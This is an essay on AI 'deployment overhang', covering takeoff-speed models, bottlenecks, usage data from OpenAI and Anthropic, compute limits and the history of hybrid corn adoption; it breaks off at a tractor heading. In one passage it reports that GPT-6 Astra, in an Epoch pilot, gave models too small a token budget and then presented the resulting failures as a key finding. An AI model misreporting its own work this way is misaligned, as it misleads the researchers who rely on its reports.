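# Deployment overhang: whether delayed AI adoption could catch up suddenly, and what past technologies suggest

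## The argument that unused AI capability could be released suddenly

An insurance firm employs thirty clerks who read claim letters, compare them with the policy and type the outcome into a database. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, could do most of this work for less than the clerks' wages. The firm has not bought one because its records are in a twenty-year-old system that no agent can log into, nobody on the staff is responsible for changing that, and the lawyers have not settled who is liable for a wrongly refused claim.

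Deployment overhang is the total of such gaps across firms, public offices and individuals. It consists of AI capability that would be worth using now but that nobody uses. OpenAI's term "capability overhang" means nearly the same thing. Capability here means what a system can do when properly set up and supplied. Adoption is its use in work by a person, firm or state, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy. The adoption lag is the time between a capability becoming available and its general use.

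Most technologies have had an overhang, and a slow decline in one is unremarkable. The question with AI is whether there could be a sharp catch-up, a period in which the lag shrinks and use grows faster than capability. A catch-up within months would leave workers, markets and governments far less time to adjust than earlier technologies gave them. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

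1. AI capability grows faster than people put it to use.
2. A good part of the unused capability is worth using at today's prices, counting the cost of setting it up and checking its work.
3. It stays available. The models remain on sale and legal, and there are enough chips to run them for everyone who wants them.
4. Some event, a trigger, can shorten the lag for many users at once. It might be a fall in cost, a crisis, a rival's move or the arrival of a missing part.

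Someone can accept that AI is used less than it could be and still reject the idea that use could catch up suddenly, either because most of the unused capability is for things not yet worth doing or because nothing could make thousands of separate organisations adopt AI at the same time. Most of the dispute is about these two points. The supply of chips probably deserves more attention than it gets, since a rush of new users would all need computing power at once and bid up its price.

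### Capability and impact

The argument draws heavily on the distinction between capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff in Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Capabilities takeoff is the speed at which AI systems improve around human level. Impact takeoff is the speed at which their effect on some domain, such as the economy, grows over the same period. Davidson measures capabilities takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work, by economic value, and AI that could readily do all of it. AI could "readily" do a task if handing it over would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and workflow changes. On this definition, overhang is the work that AI could readily do but does not do.

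Davidson guessed that capability would take about three years to cover that distance. He guessed that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20 percent to more than 95 percent of economic tasks, assuming the systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their makers intend. Together, these guesses imply that the lag grows by roughly seven years over that period. His central expectation is therefore that the overhang will grow, with no catch-up, at least at first.

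He gave three reasons for the slower pace of impact. New technologies, including computers and the internet, have typically taken decades to show up in economic growth. Workers and organisations that stand to be displaced will try to block deployment. And people will be cautious, perhaps unreasonably, about handing decisions to machines, even with strong evidence that the machines are safe. He held this conclusion weakly and expected much shorter delays in AI research, where regulation is light and the people building the systems are also their first users.

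His main exception is AI labs. A lab whose systems can speed up its own research may prefer building a better system to selling the current one. Once the feedback loop between better AI and faster research ends, the remaining incentive is to deploy, and Davidson thought an "extremely fast impact takeoff" could follow. In this scenario a few companies hold the overhang, so a handful of decisions could release it on the supply side. Old databases and cautious lawyers would still slow buyers down, though Davidson suggested that superhuman systems might help there too, for instance by persuading regulators in good faith that wider use would cure diseases. He also saw reasons why labs might not hold back as much: easy commercial uses bring in money and investors, and competitors could specialise in AI for the wider economy.

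Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* states that impact takeoff will be faster than capabilities takeoff if delays to broad adoption get shorter as AI gets more advanced. This is the general condition for a catch-up, but why delays would get shorter is an open question.

### The "sonic boom"

One answer is that automating part of a job is difficult, because the tasks in most jobs depend on one another and offices are organised around one person having the full context. Firms can reorganise so that a machine does a fifth of the work, but this normally takes years or decades. If AI goes from doing a fifth of the work to all of it in three years, most firms will not have finished that first reorganisation.

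Davidson's report contains a toy model of this. Suppose that all jobs draw on the same 100 small tasks, that each job needs 90 of them, and that a firm can bring AI into a job only once AI can do 80 of those 90. AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, so its capability rises steadily. A typical job sees no automation until AI has mastered about 89 of the 100 tasks, and nearly every job goes from no automation to full automation as AI masters the last eleven. The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the threshold of 80, but the model shows that use can jump without a jump in capability.

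The name "sonic boom" comes from an aircraft catching up with its own sound waves, so that they arrive all at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner described this effect for commercial AI in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that intermediate models take a lot of tedious work to fit into a firm's routines, whereas a "drop-in remote worker" would be an agent that a firm can onboard like a new employee, with access to its messages, documents and software. If the drop-in worker arrives before firms have finished integrating earlier models, the economic value of AI could jump in a "somewhat discontinuous" way.

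In this scenario, firms never make full use of their half-integrated models, and a newer model that is easy to install spreads quickly instead. Strictly speaking, the jump doesn't come from the older models' unused capability, so a survey of what firms fail to do with last year's models would be a poor guide to its size.

### Bottlenecks

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, gives a more piecemeal account in *The Shape of AI* (2025). He argues that AI is full of bottlenecks because its abilities are so uneven. A bottleneck is the one missing part that keeps an otherwise capable system out of use. In one of his examples, a research team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of the medical evidence on a question. The work took two days, compared with about twelve work-years by traditional methods, and the model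 was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1 percent of the errors, but they were enough to keep a human expert in the process.

Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. It means a weak point that holds back the rest of a system. Engineers concentrate on fixing it, and when they succeed the whole system moves forward at once. For over a year, language models had been able to work out what should go on presentation slides, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. In late 2025 Google released an image generator good enough to draw each slide as a picture, and the models' ability to plan slides suddenly became useful. Mollick expects many such "lurches", with little warning of each.

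This is good evidence that a single fault can keep AI capability unused, and that fixing it can make that capability usable overnight. It is weaker evidence about adoption, since offices still have to start using a tool that can make good slides. Mollick also describes bottlenecks that no laboratory can fix, writing that institutions "move at institution speed". Even if AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, clinical trials still need patients and time, and the US drug regulator still requires human review.

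### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base a general thesis on that point. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) classes AI with electricity and the internet, whose transformative effects took decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they restate the economic part of the thesis, arguing that many "speed limits" delay a new capability's effect on the economy because people have to build products, reorganise workflows and get through regulation.

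The thesis depends on separating stages that talk of "AI progress" tends to merge. In Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, invention produces a method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion then begins with early adopters and ends with adaptation, when people and organisations change what they do. Benchmarks measure only the first stage. The slides also show how far a count of users can mislead: 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. (The figures predate the spread of agents.)

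This argument makes two claims, the stronger of which is that organisations change at human speed. That bears on whether any trigger could shorten the lag for many of them together. The second claim is that slow adoption also holds back invention. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes this as progress through feedback between research and real-world use. If so, capability could never run far ahead of use, and a large overhang could not form. The pace of model progress through 2026 is evidence against a strong version of this second claim, but not against the first, especially in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and labs can train without waiting for customers.

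Supporters of rapid diffusion reply that history is the wrong guide because AI might help with its own adoption, which earlier technologies such as electric motors could not do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the two positions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, and find that current evidence fits both. Chatbots gained users at record speed, but effects on the wider economy were hard to find, which could mean that integration is slow or only that it is at an early stage. They suspect that the question may stay open until people can observe what happens when far more capable systems meet the same barriers.

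In *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note on how AI-driven growth might spread between countries, Latham-Proença (2026) notes that all our historical adoption lags come from technologies with ordinary payoffs. Much larger payoffs should speed up adoption where weak incentives were the obstacle, but they may do little where the obstacle is a shortage of electricity, skills or machines. The question of sudden release may therefore be easier to answer for a particular overhang, by looking at what is holding users back.

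### What a shrinking lag does to growth

The relation between capability and use fits in one line. Let c(t) be capability at time t, and suppose that use at any moment equals the capability of L years earlier:

u(t) = c(t − L)

If L can itself change over time, the growth of use is

u′(t) = c′(t − L) × (1 − L′)

where L′ is the change in the lag per year. With a constant lag, L′ is zero, and the curve of use is simply the curve of capability moved L years to the right. This already corrects a common intuition. Slow adoption, if it is uniformly slow, postpones the effects of AI without making them any gentler. When the lag shrinks, L′ is negative, the factor in brackets exceeds one, and use grows faster than capability did.

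Suppose AI capability doubles every year and use lags five years behind, so that use stands at 1/32 of capability. If the lag shrinks to two years over the next year, use goes through four years of capability growth in that year and rises 16-fold. With a constant lag, it would double.

The size of the release depends only on how far the lag falls, and its sharpness depends on how quickly. Cutting the lag by three years adds three doublings of use, after which use again grows at the pace of capability. If that cut were spread over six years, use would grow about 2.8-fold a year, which is fast but not the same kind of shock. Davidson's guesses of three and ten years correspond to an L′ of about +0.7, so use advances at less than a third of the speed of capability.

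### The S-curve and the 10–90 time

A single lag for the whole economy is a simplification, since some users move early and others late. Diffusion usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

where F is adoption as a share of its final level, t₀ is the date at which it reaches one half, and κ (kappa) is the rate. One way to arrive at this curve is by contagion. If people adopt after contact with those who already have, new adoption is proportional both to the share who have adopted and to the share who have not, so F′ = κF(1 − F).

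The 10–90 time, the number of years adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, is a convenient measure of sharpness. The logistic curve reaches 10 percent when κ(t − t₀) equals −ln 9 and 90 percent when it equals +ln 9, so the 10–90 time is 2 ln 9 / κ, or about 4.39/κ. The curve is steepest at the halfway point, where F(1 − F) is a quarter and the slope is κ/4. If κ is 0.44 per year, the 10–90 time is about ten years, and adoption rises by about 11 percentage points in its fastest year. If the 10–90 time were one year, the slope at the midpoint would be ten times as steep.

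### Falling costs and break-even points

A cost-threshold model can produce an S-curve without contagion. Each user adopts the technology as soon as its cost drops below their personal break-even point, regardless of what other users do. Latham-Proença applies this type of model to tasks. A firm hands a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a person, so firms automate harder and harder tasks as machine costs fall. Adoption traces an S-curve if costs fall at a steady percentage rate and the logarithms of the break-even points have a bell-shaped distribution. The 10–90 time is then proportional to the spread of the break-even points divided by the rate at which costs fall.

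Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

If break-even points follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, about two thirds of users lie between a tenth of the median and ten times the median. Adoption would then rise from 10 to 90 percent as cost fell 366-fold, or 2.56 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. If costs fell 13-fold a year, this would take 2.56 × ln 10 / ln 13, or about 2.3 years. With the same users, it would take about 16.5 years if costs fell by 30 percent a year, or by half about every two years.

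The gap between users' adoption dates shrinks in the same proportion. A user whose break-even point is a tenth of another's waits six and a half years longer at the slower rate of decline and about eleven months longer at the faster one. A faster fall in cost affects all users at once, so it triggers adoption without a separate crisis or breakthrough.

However, the factor of ten is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real spread. Latham-Proença considered deriving the length of the transition from cost data in this way but decided against it, concluding that neither the costs nor the spread of task difficulty can be measured well enough. The note instead sets the transition at 15 years by judgement, with a few years for AI research and software-heavy industries and roughly another decade for construction, power, factories, regulation and reorganisation.

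A true overhang exists only where something besides cost, such as habit, ignorance, fear of blame or a rule, holds back users who would already gain from the technology. In a pure cost-threshold model there is no overhang, because everyone who would gain has already adopted the technology and the rest are right to wait. Adoption can still rise very sharply in this model, but the capability that looks unused from outside does not yet cover its costs.

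### Costs that do not fall

Epoch AI's figure is for the cost of getting an answer from a model. The insurance firm in the opening example would also have to pay for connecting the agent to its records, rewriting its procedures and having someone check the results. These costs are mostly for people's time and do not fall 13-fold a year.

Even a small cost of this kind changes the curve a great deal. Consider an example with the same spread of break-even points, in which 10 percent of users have adopted at the start. The model makes up nine tenths of the total cost at that point, and integration and supervision make up the rest.

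| Years after 10% adoption | All costs fall 13-fold a year | Integration tenth never falls | Integration tenth falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 30% | 34% |
| 2 | 83% | 38% | 49% |
| 5 | over 99% | 39% | 69% |
| 10 | over 99% | 39% | 90% |

Integration starts as a tenth of the total cost but ends up determining almost the entire pace of adoption. If the integration cost never falls, adoption stalls at 39 percent, however cheap the model becomes. If it falls by 30 percent a year, adoption reaches 90 percent after ten years instead of 2.3.

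The stalled case also shows how a sudden release could happen. If a new product suddenly cut the integration cost tenfold, adoption could rise from 39 to 76 percent without any improvement in the model's abilities. The tenfold cut represents the arrival of Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker or the removal of one of Mollick's bottlenecks.

The best-known measurement of such costs concerns computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises the study; the "last mile" is the work of adapting a general model to one employer's task. The study identified 414 tasks in the US economy that computer vision could take over, asked people who do them how accurate a system would have to be, and compared the cost of building it with 2022 wages. For example, a small bakery might employ five bakers at $48,000 a year each, who spend about 6 percent of their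 work checking the quality of ingredients. A vision system could save the bakery at most about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A large industrial bakery might well save more than it spent.

Across the whole economy, only 23 percent of the pay for such vision tasks went to work worth automating. The other 77 percent counts as overhang only if we include everything the technology can do, whether or not it is worth using now. Some tasks would not justify a $1,000 system, while others would justify one costing $100 million. Because break-even points varied so widely, costs had to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise in a straight line. Brookings adds that data or staff costs will become the bottleneck if they fall more slowly than computing costs, which is the pattern in the table.

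But the same study describes a change that could trigger much more adoption. If providers sold vision systems to whole industries as a service, at competitive prices, the share of pay worth automating would rise from 23 percent to as much as 88 percent, entirely because many customers would split the fixed cost.

It is uncertain how far this applies to today's agents. The vision systems in the study needed fresh data and training for each use, whereas a general-purpose agent can often start from written instructions, and companies already sell such agents as a service. Adapting an agent to many office tasks therefore probably takes less work than adapting a vision system to the bakery. Agents that can write software may reduce that work further by building their own connections to a firm's old systems. The cost of supervision will be harder to bring down, because people must be paid to check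 an agent's work and their wages are not falling.

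## How much AI capability is going unused in 2026

Measuring a deployment overhang requires one number for what AI could usefully do and another for what people do with it, and neither quantity has an agreed unit. The two best-known attempts come from companies that sell AI. OpenAI compared its heaviest users with its typical ones, and Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could speed up with the tasks its customers bring to its model, Claude. Both found a wide gap, but how much of it would be worth closing today is harder to establish.

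### OpenAI's power users

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. To estimate it, the company measured the use of "thinking capabilities" by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. It looked only at subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, so that everyone had the same models and tools. A power user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message, so power users set the model harder problems and also send it more of them. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber.

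Across more than 70 countries, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, probably in part because of who subscribes there. Where $20 is a large part of a monthly income, as OpenAI acknowledges, the people who pay it may be unusually keen users.

The sevenfold figure measures inequality among users, not how far any of them are from the limits of the technology. If every subscriber doubled their use, the ratio would still be seven, although less capability would go unused. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy for this reason. Reasoning tokens also measure the model's effort rather than the benefit to the user. Someone who has ChatGPT correct the grammar of three emails a day may already be getting everything she needs from it.

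heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes a similar complaint about another of the company's figures, that 19 percent of active ChatGPT Enterprise users have never used its data analysis tool. Some of those people may have no data to analyse.

A second definition, in OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), is closer to deployment overhang because it compares what AI systems can do with the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. But the essay supports it with the same sevenfold ratio, which doesn't measure value. The nearest thing to evidence on value is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of ChatGPT's advanced features reported saving more time. The savings are self-reported, and people whose jobs suit AI would both use more features and save more time.

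OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the finding. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now runs the company's programme for governments, presented the report in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), alongside new offers to governments in education, health and cybersecurity. heise online pointed out that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use. This doesn't make the usage data wrong, but it helps to explain why the company treats light use of its product as a problem for governments to solve.

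### Tasks that AI could speed up

In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure based on the tasks that make up around 800 occupations, as listed in a US database called O*NET. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had rated these tasks by whether a language model could make them at least twice as fast to complete. A task scored 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise.

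Anthropic compared these ratings with its own traffic. It counted a task as covered if the task appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that people handed over completely got full weight, and tasks they worked through with Claude got half. The company then averaged the scores for each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

For computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score was 94 percent and the observed score was 33 percent. Office and administrative work had a theoretical score of 90 percent. Among individual occupations, computer programmers had the highest observed coverage, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers had 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers were in occupations with no coverage, such as cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

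Some features of the method make the gap look wider than it is. Anthropic can't see the work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. And because work shared between a person and Claude gets half weight, a profession that used Claude for every task, but always in this shared way, would score only 50 percent. Other features make the gap look narrower. The theoretical ratings reflect the language models of early 2023, and today's agents can do much that the raters would have ruled out. Coverage can also overstate use, because a task counts once it appears often enough, no matter how many workers still do it by hand. Programmers' score of 75 percent therefore doesn't mean that Claude does three quarters of the programming.

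A more basic problem is that the ratings leave out cost and permission. One task the raters considered fully feasible is authorising drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. The company suggests that feasible tasks in general may not show up because of legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks, any of which could apply here. If a doctor must read and sign every refill, a machine that drafts the authorisation saves her very little.

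Businesses often leave AI capability unused because they can't give the model the information it needs. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, studied firms that build Claude into their own software and concluded that complex uses depend on giving the model the right context. Some firms would first have to modernise their data and reorganise how they collect it. Price seemed to matter less, since the tasks these firms used Claude for most tended to be the more expensive ones. But the sample includes only paying customers, so it leaves out firms that decided against using Claude because of the price.

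### How many firms use AI

Surveys of firms aren't limited to one company's customers, but their results depend heavily on what is asked. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and about 10 percent said yes that autumn. The Bureau then widened the question to cover AI use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and by the end of the year the share was roughly 17 percent.

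The payments company Ramp counts a firm as having adopted AI if it pays for an AI product through Ramp's cards or invoices. By this measure, about 45 percent of its US business customers had adopted AI in autumn 2025. Ramp's customers lean towards technology firms, which raises the figure, but its index also misses firms that use only free accounts or AI features bundled into other software.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any technology on a list that includes text analysis, speech recognition and image recognition. In 2025, 20 percent said they did, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. Much of that list predates ChatGPT, so a factory with a camera that spots faulty parts counts as a user even if nobody there has ever used a chatbot.

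Workers report much more AI use than firms do. Appel and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 40 percent of US employees said they used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. This is compatible with the Census figures because the Census counts a five-person café and a bank with 50,000 staff as one firm each, and because employees often use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it.

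All these numbers are about a year old, and use has grown since. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily AI use had more than doubled. However, none of the surveys measures how extensively adopters use AI. A firm with a single ChatGPT subscription in the marketing department counts the same as an insurer that has AI agents handle its claims letters, so adoption could reach 100 percent on any of these measures while most of the overhang remained.

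### Unused, or not good enough?

The technology analyst Benedict Evans blames light use on the products themselves. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that a chatbot hasn't changed people's lives if they open it a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day. Talk of a capability gap seems to him "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that meets a need many people have.

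This is a strong objection to OpenAI's framing, which faults the users, but a weaker objection to the idea of a sudden release of unused capability. The models may be able to do useful work that is hard to get from a chat window. If so, a better product could raise use quickly, as a new image generator did for presentation slides. A sudden release would be less likely if the models themselves don't yet do the work well enough.

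*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly and that require a model to gather context and use tools. Six models attempted the 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee, with 100 percent meaning that it could safely hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

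The models did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worse when it required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who trusted that report would have been worse off than with no report.

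*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives November results for six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

That 17-point difference between models with similar benchmark scores suggests that benchmarks are an unreliable measure of usable capability. OpenAI's overhang report comes close to using one that way. It cites a result on the company's own benchmark, GDPval, in which GPT-5.2 completed about 70 percent of specialised tasks from 44 occupations to the level of an industry expert. If that result is taken as the measure of what AI can do, the overhang in office work is enormous, but by Epoch's test there is very little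 that an employer could hand over completely.

Epoch's test is small and reflects the standards of one research organisation. It also measures only full automation, although a flawed draft can still save time. If an analyst needs ten hours to write a report, but only four to brief a model and then check and repair its draft, the model saves six hours. The saving depends on how easy the mistakes are to find. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the newest Claude model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He also finds that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. If mistakes become rarer but subtler, checking might not get much faster.

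Models would probably do better at the insurance clerks' work in the previous section than at research, because that work is better defined. Epoch dropped one of its own tasks, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen to other tasks as models reach the required standard. Use would then rise rapidly, but the rise would come from new capability, with little accumulated overhang.

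### The computing limit

Even reliable, affordable and legal agents need chips to run on. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Inference means running a trained model. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, and newer chips better suited to running agents account for much of the difference.

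Agents need a lot of computing power because they read so much text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text Nvidia's latest generation of chips, which provides about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could produce with a large open model called Kimi K2.6. If each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, roughly the length of a long article, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens of output per second. If each request contained 128,000 tokens, as an agent's might after it has read through a company's files, the chips could produce only 500 million tokens per second.

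Demand could plausibly exceed that. About 14 million software engineers use AI every day. If they all used it as heavily as some Apple engineers are allowed to, they alone would need about 4 billion tokens per second, eight times the long-request capacity of these chips. If they used it at the rate reported for Meta's employees, they would need about 200 million. These estimates differ widely, but Epoch AI found that its rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold a year, while capacity at a fixed model size was growing 3.4-fold.

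When customers want more computing power than the chips can supply, providers must raise prices or ration access. Anthropic has already cut quotas during busy hours and encouraged customers to work at quieter times. Developers have complained of usage limits that appear to reflect a shortage of computing power, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*.

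This puts a ceiling on how sharp a general catch-up can be. Suppose the chips are fully busy and some trigger makes customers want m times as much computing. If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, the time until it can serve them all at the old price, in years, is

T = ln m / ln 4.6

OpenAI equates seven times the thinking power with seven times the computing power, so m = 7 if all customers raised their consumption by the ratio between its typical and its power users. T is then 1.28 years, or about 15 months. If all customers wanted the extra computing within three months, capacity would have grown by only 46 percent, enough to meet about a fifth of total demand. If demand is inversely proportional to price, so that doubling the price halves it, the price would have to rise almost fivefold to bring demand down to capacity.

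The ceiling limits the amount of computing, so more efficient models could do more work within it. If users could switch to models that needed a third as much computing for the same job, the 15 months would shrink to under seven. Some switching is likely because the cost of a given level of performance has been falling so fast. Everyday uses could move to smaller models, while the largest ones go to whoever pays most.

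AI use can also grow much faster in a small group than in total. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was growing at a pace that would multiply it by about 4,000 over a full year. A few thousand people with first claim on a company's chips can keep up that pace for a while, but a whole economy can't.

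The limit may be much looser in a few years. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. They base this on projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need, and slow data-centre construction could delay the chips' use. If a trigger came in 2028 rather than 2026, far more spare capacity could therefore be available, unless demand had already used it up.

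### Which parts could be released quickly

Some unused AI capability is true overhang, which rules, habits or the way organisations work hold back. The rest goes unused because it is too unreliable or too expensive, or because there aren't enough chips to run it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

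Nobody has measured how much of the gap each of these causes explains, and many tasks are held back by more than one. If regulators allowed AI to authorise drug refills, a clinic would still have to connect the model to its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Removing one obstacle frees up only the tasks that face no others, so the total gap is a poor guide to how much AI use could grow after any single change.

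| Why the capability goes unused | Evidence in 2026 | Could use rise within months? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | No model met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task | Only as models improve, one type of task at a time |
| Not worth its full cost | Many tasks don't justify the price of a top model | Yes, where the model is the main expense; much less so where set-up and checking are |
| Blocked by rules, habits or organisation | Claude's traffic showed no drug-refill authorisations; some firms' data is not ready for agents | Yes, where one rule or missing software connection is the last obstacle; reorganising a firm usually takes years |
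| Short of computing power | Providers limit use at busy hours | Yes for a small group that can outbid others; a sevenfold rise for everyone would take about 15 months at the recent growth rate |

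## Hybrid corn, tractors and chatbots: how steep adoption curves have been

Iowa farmers planted hybrid seed on 6 percent of their corn land in 1935 and on 90 percent in 1940, one of the steepest adoption curves on record. The economist Zvi Griliches used records of this change in a classic study of how technologies spread. With his method, researchers can compare how steep very different adoption curves are.

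### Hybrid corn

Breeders produce hybrid corn by inbreeding separate lines for several years and then crossing them. The hybrids yield more than ordinary corn, but seed saved from a hybrid crop does poorly, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. Each hybrid suits only certain regions, partly because growing seasons differ, so breeders had to repeat much of the work for each part of the country.

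Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Each curve has a start date, a slope and a ceiling. The ceiling is the share at which adoption levels off, which was 100 percent in Iowa and about 60 percent in Mississippi. The start date is when hybrids reached a tenth of that ceiling, and the slope is the rate at which they then spread. He tried different ceilings until the data, plotted on special graph paper, lay on a straight line, and calculated the other two numbers from that line.

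Dividing 4.39 by his slopes gives the 10–90 times. Iowa took 4.3 years, Illinois 5.6, Georgia 8.8 and Tennessee 12.9.

The country took longer than any of these states. Hybrids covered 0.1 percent of US corn land in 1933, reached half within ten years, and passed 90 percent by 1956, according to government figures reported by Marketplace (2013). No state reached 10 percent before about 1936, so the national 10–90 time was at most about 20 years. The national curve was flatter mainly because the states started at different times. Georgia started about twelve years after Iowa, long after Iowa had finished.

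The same thing happened within states. Minnesota took 5.6 years, but the three Minnesota districts that Griliches analysed took between 3.2 and 4.3 years. AI adoption could look just as gradual in national statistics even if industries switch one after another, each within a few years. Workers would experience the faster change in their own industry.

Georgia started late mostly because good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, partly because seed companies went first to the regions where they expected to earn most. Their salesmen called on each farmer in the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, but this would have cost too much in the South, where farms grew little corn and lay far apart. Griliches also found that, on average, an area reached the 10 percent mark about two years after hybrids first clearly beat ordinary corn in official field tests. So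 for most of the twelve years, Georgia had no overhang, because its farmers had no suitable hybrids to plant.

### Profit and the speed of the switch

Once good seed was on sale, farmers switched fastest where they had the most to gain. Griliches estimated that hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 percent almost everywhere. A 20 percent gain adds 8 bushels an acre on land that yields 40 bushels, but only 3 on land that yields 15. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more in total. Yield and corn acreage per farm together explained about two thirds of the variation between states in the slope of the adoption curve.

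Griliches gave two reasons why higher profits went with faster adoption. People respond faster to a bigger incentive, and they notice a big difference sooner than a small one. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), he cited a similar result from the economist Edwin Mansfield, who had studied diesel locomotives, mining machines and other industrial innovations. Mansfield could explain most of the differences in how fast these spread by the expected profit and the size of the investment required, which was very small for a bag of seed.

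The economic historian Richard Sutch disputes the start of this account. In *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought* (2011), he found from Iowa field tests that hybrids had yielded only about 9 percent more than ordinary corn between 1926 and 1933, or roughly four to six extra bushels an acre. At the Depression price of 32 cents a bushel, the extra corn was worth $1.28 to $1.92 an acre, while hybrid seed cost about $2. On these figures, a farmer who stuck with ordinary corn in 1932 chose sensibly.

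Sutch argues that the drought of 1936 was decisive in the spread of hybrid corn. Hybrids withstood it much better, and the head of one seed company recalled that in many parts of Iowa they yielded about twice as much as other corn on the same farm. Demand jumped, and the extra sales paid for research that produced better hybrids, which farmers who did not face drought then adopted too. The drought was a trigger, in the terms used here, because it revealed an advantage that few people had recognised.

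The drought can't be the whole explanation, though. *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress* (Meyers and Rhode, 2020) found that hybrids tolerated heat better than ordinary corn in Iowa but not in the other states it examined. Indiana largely escaped the severe drought, yet its 10–90 time was only 4.8 years. The drought may explain when Iowa's farmers lost their doubts, but profit better explains why so many other places switched quickly.

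### The tractor

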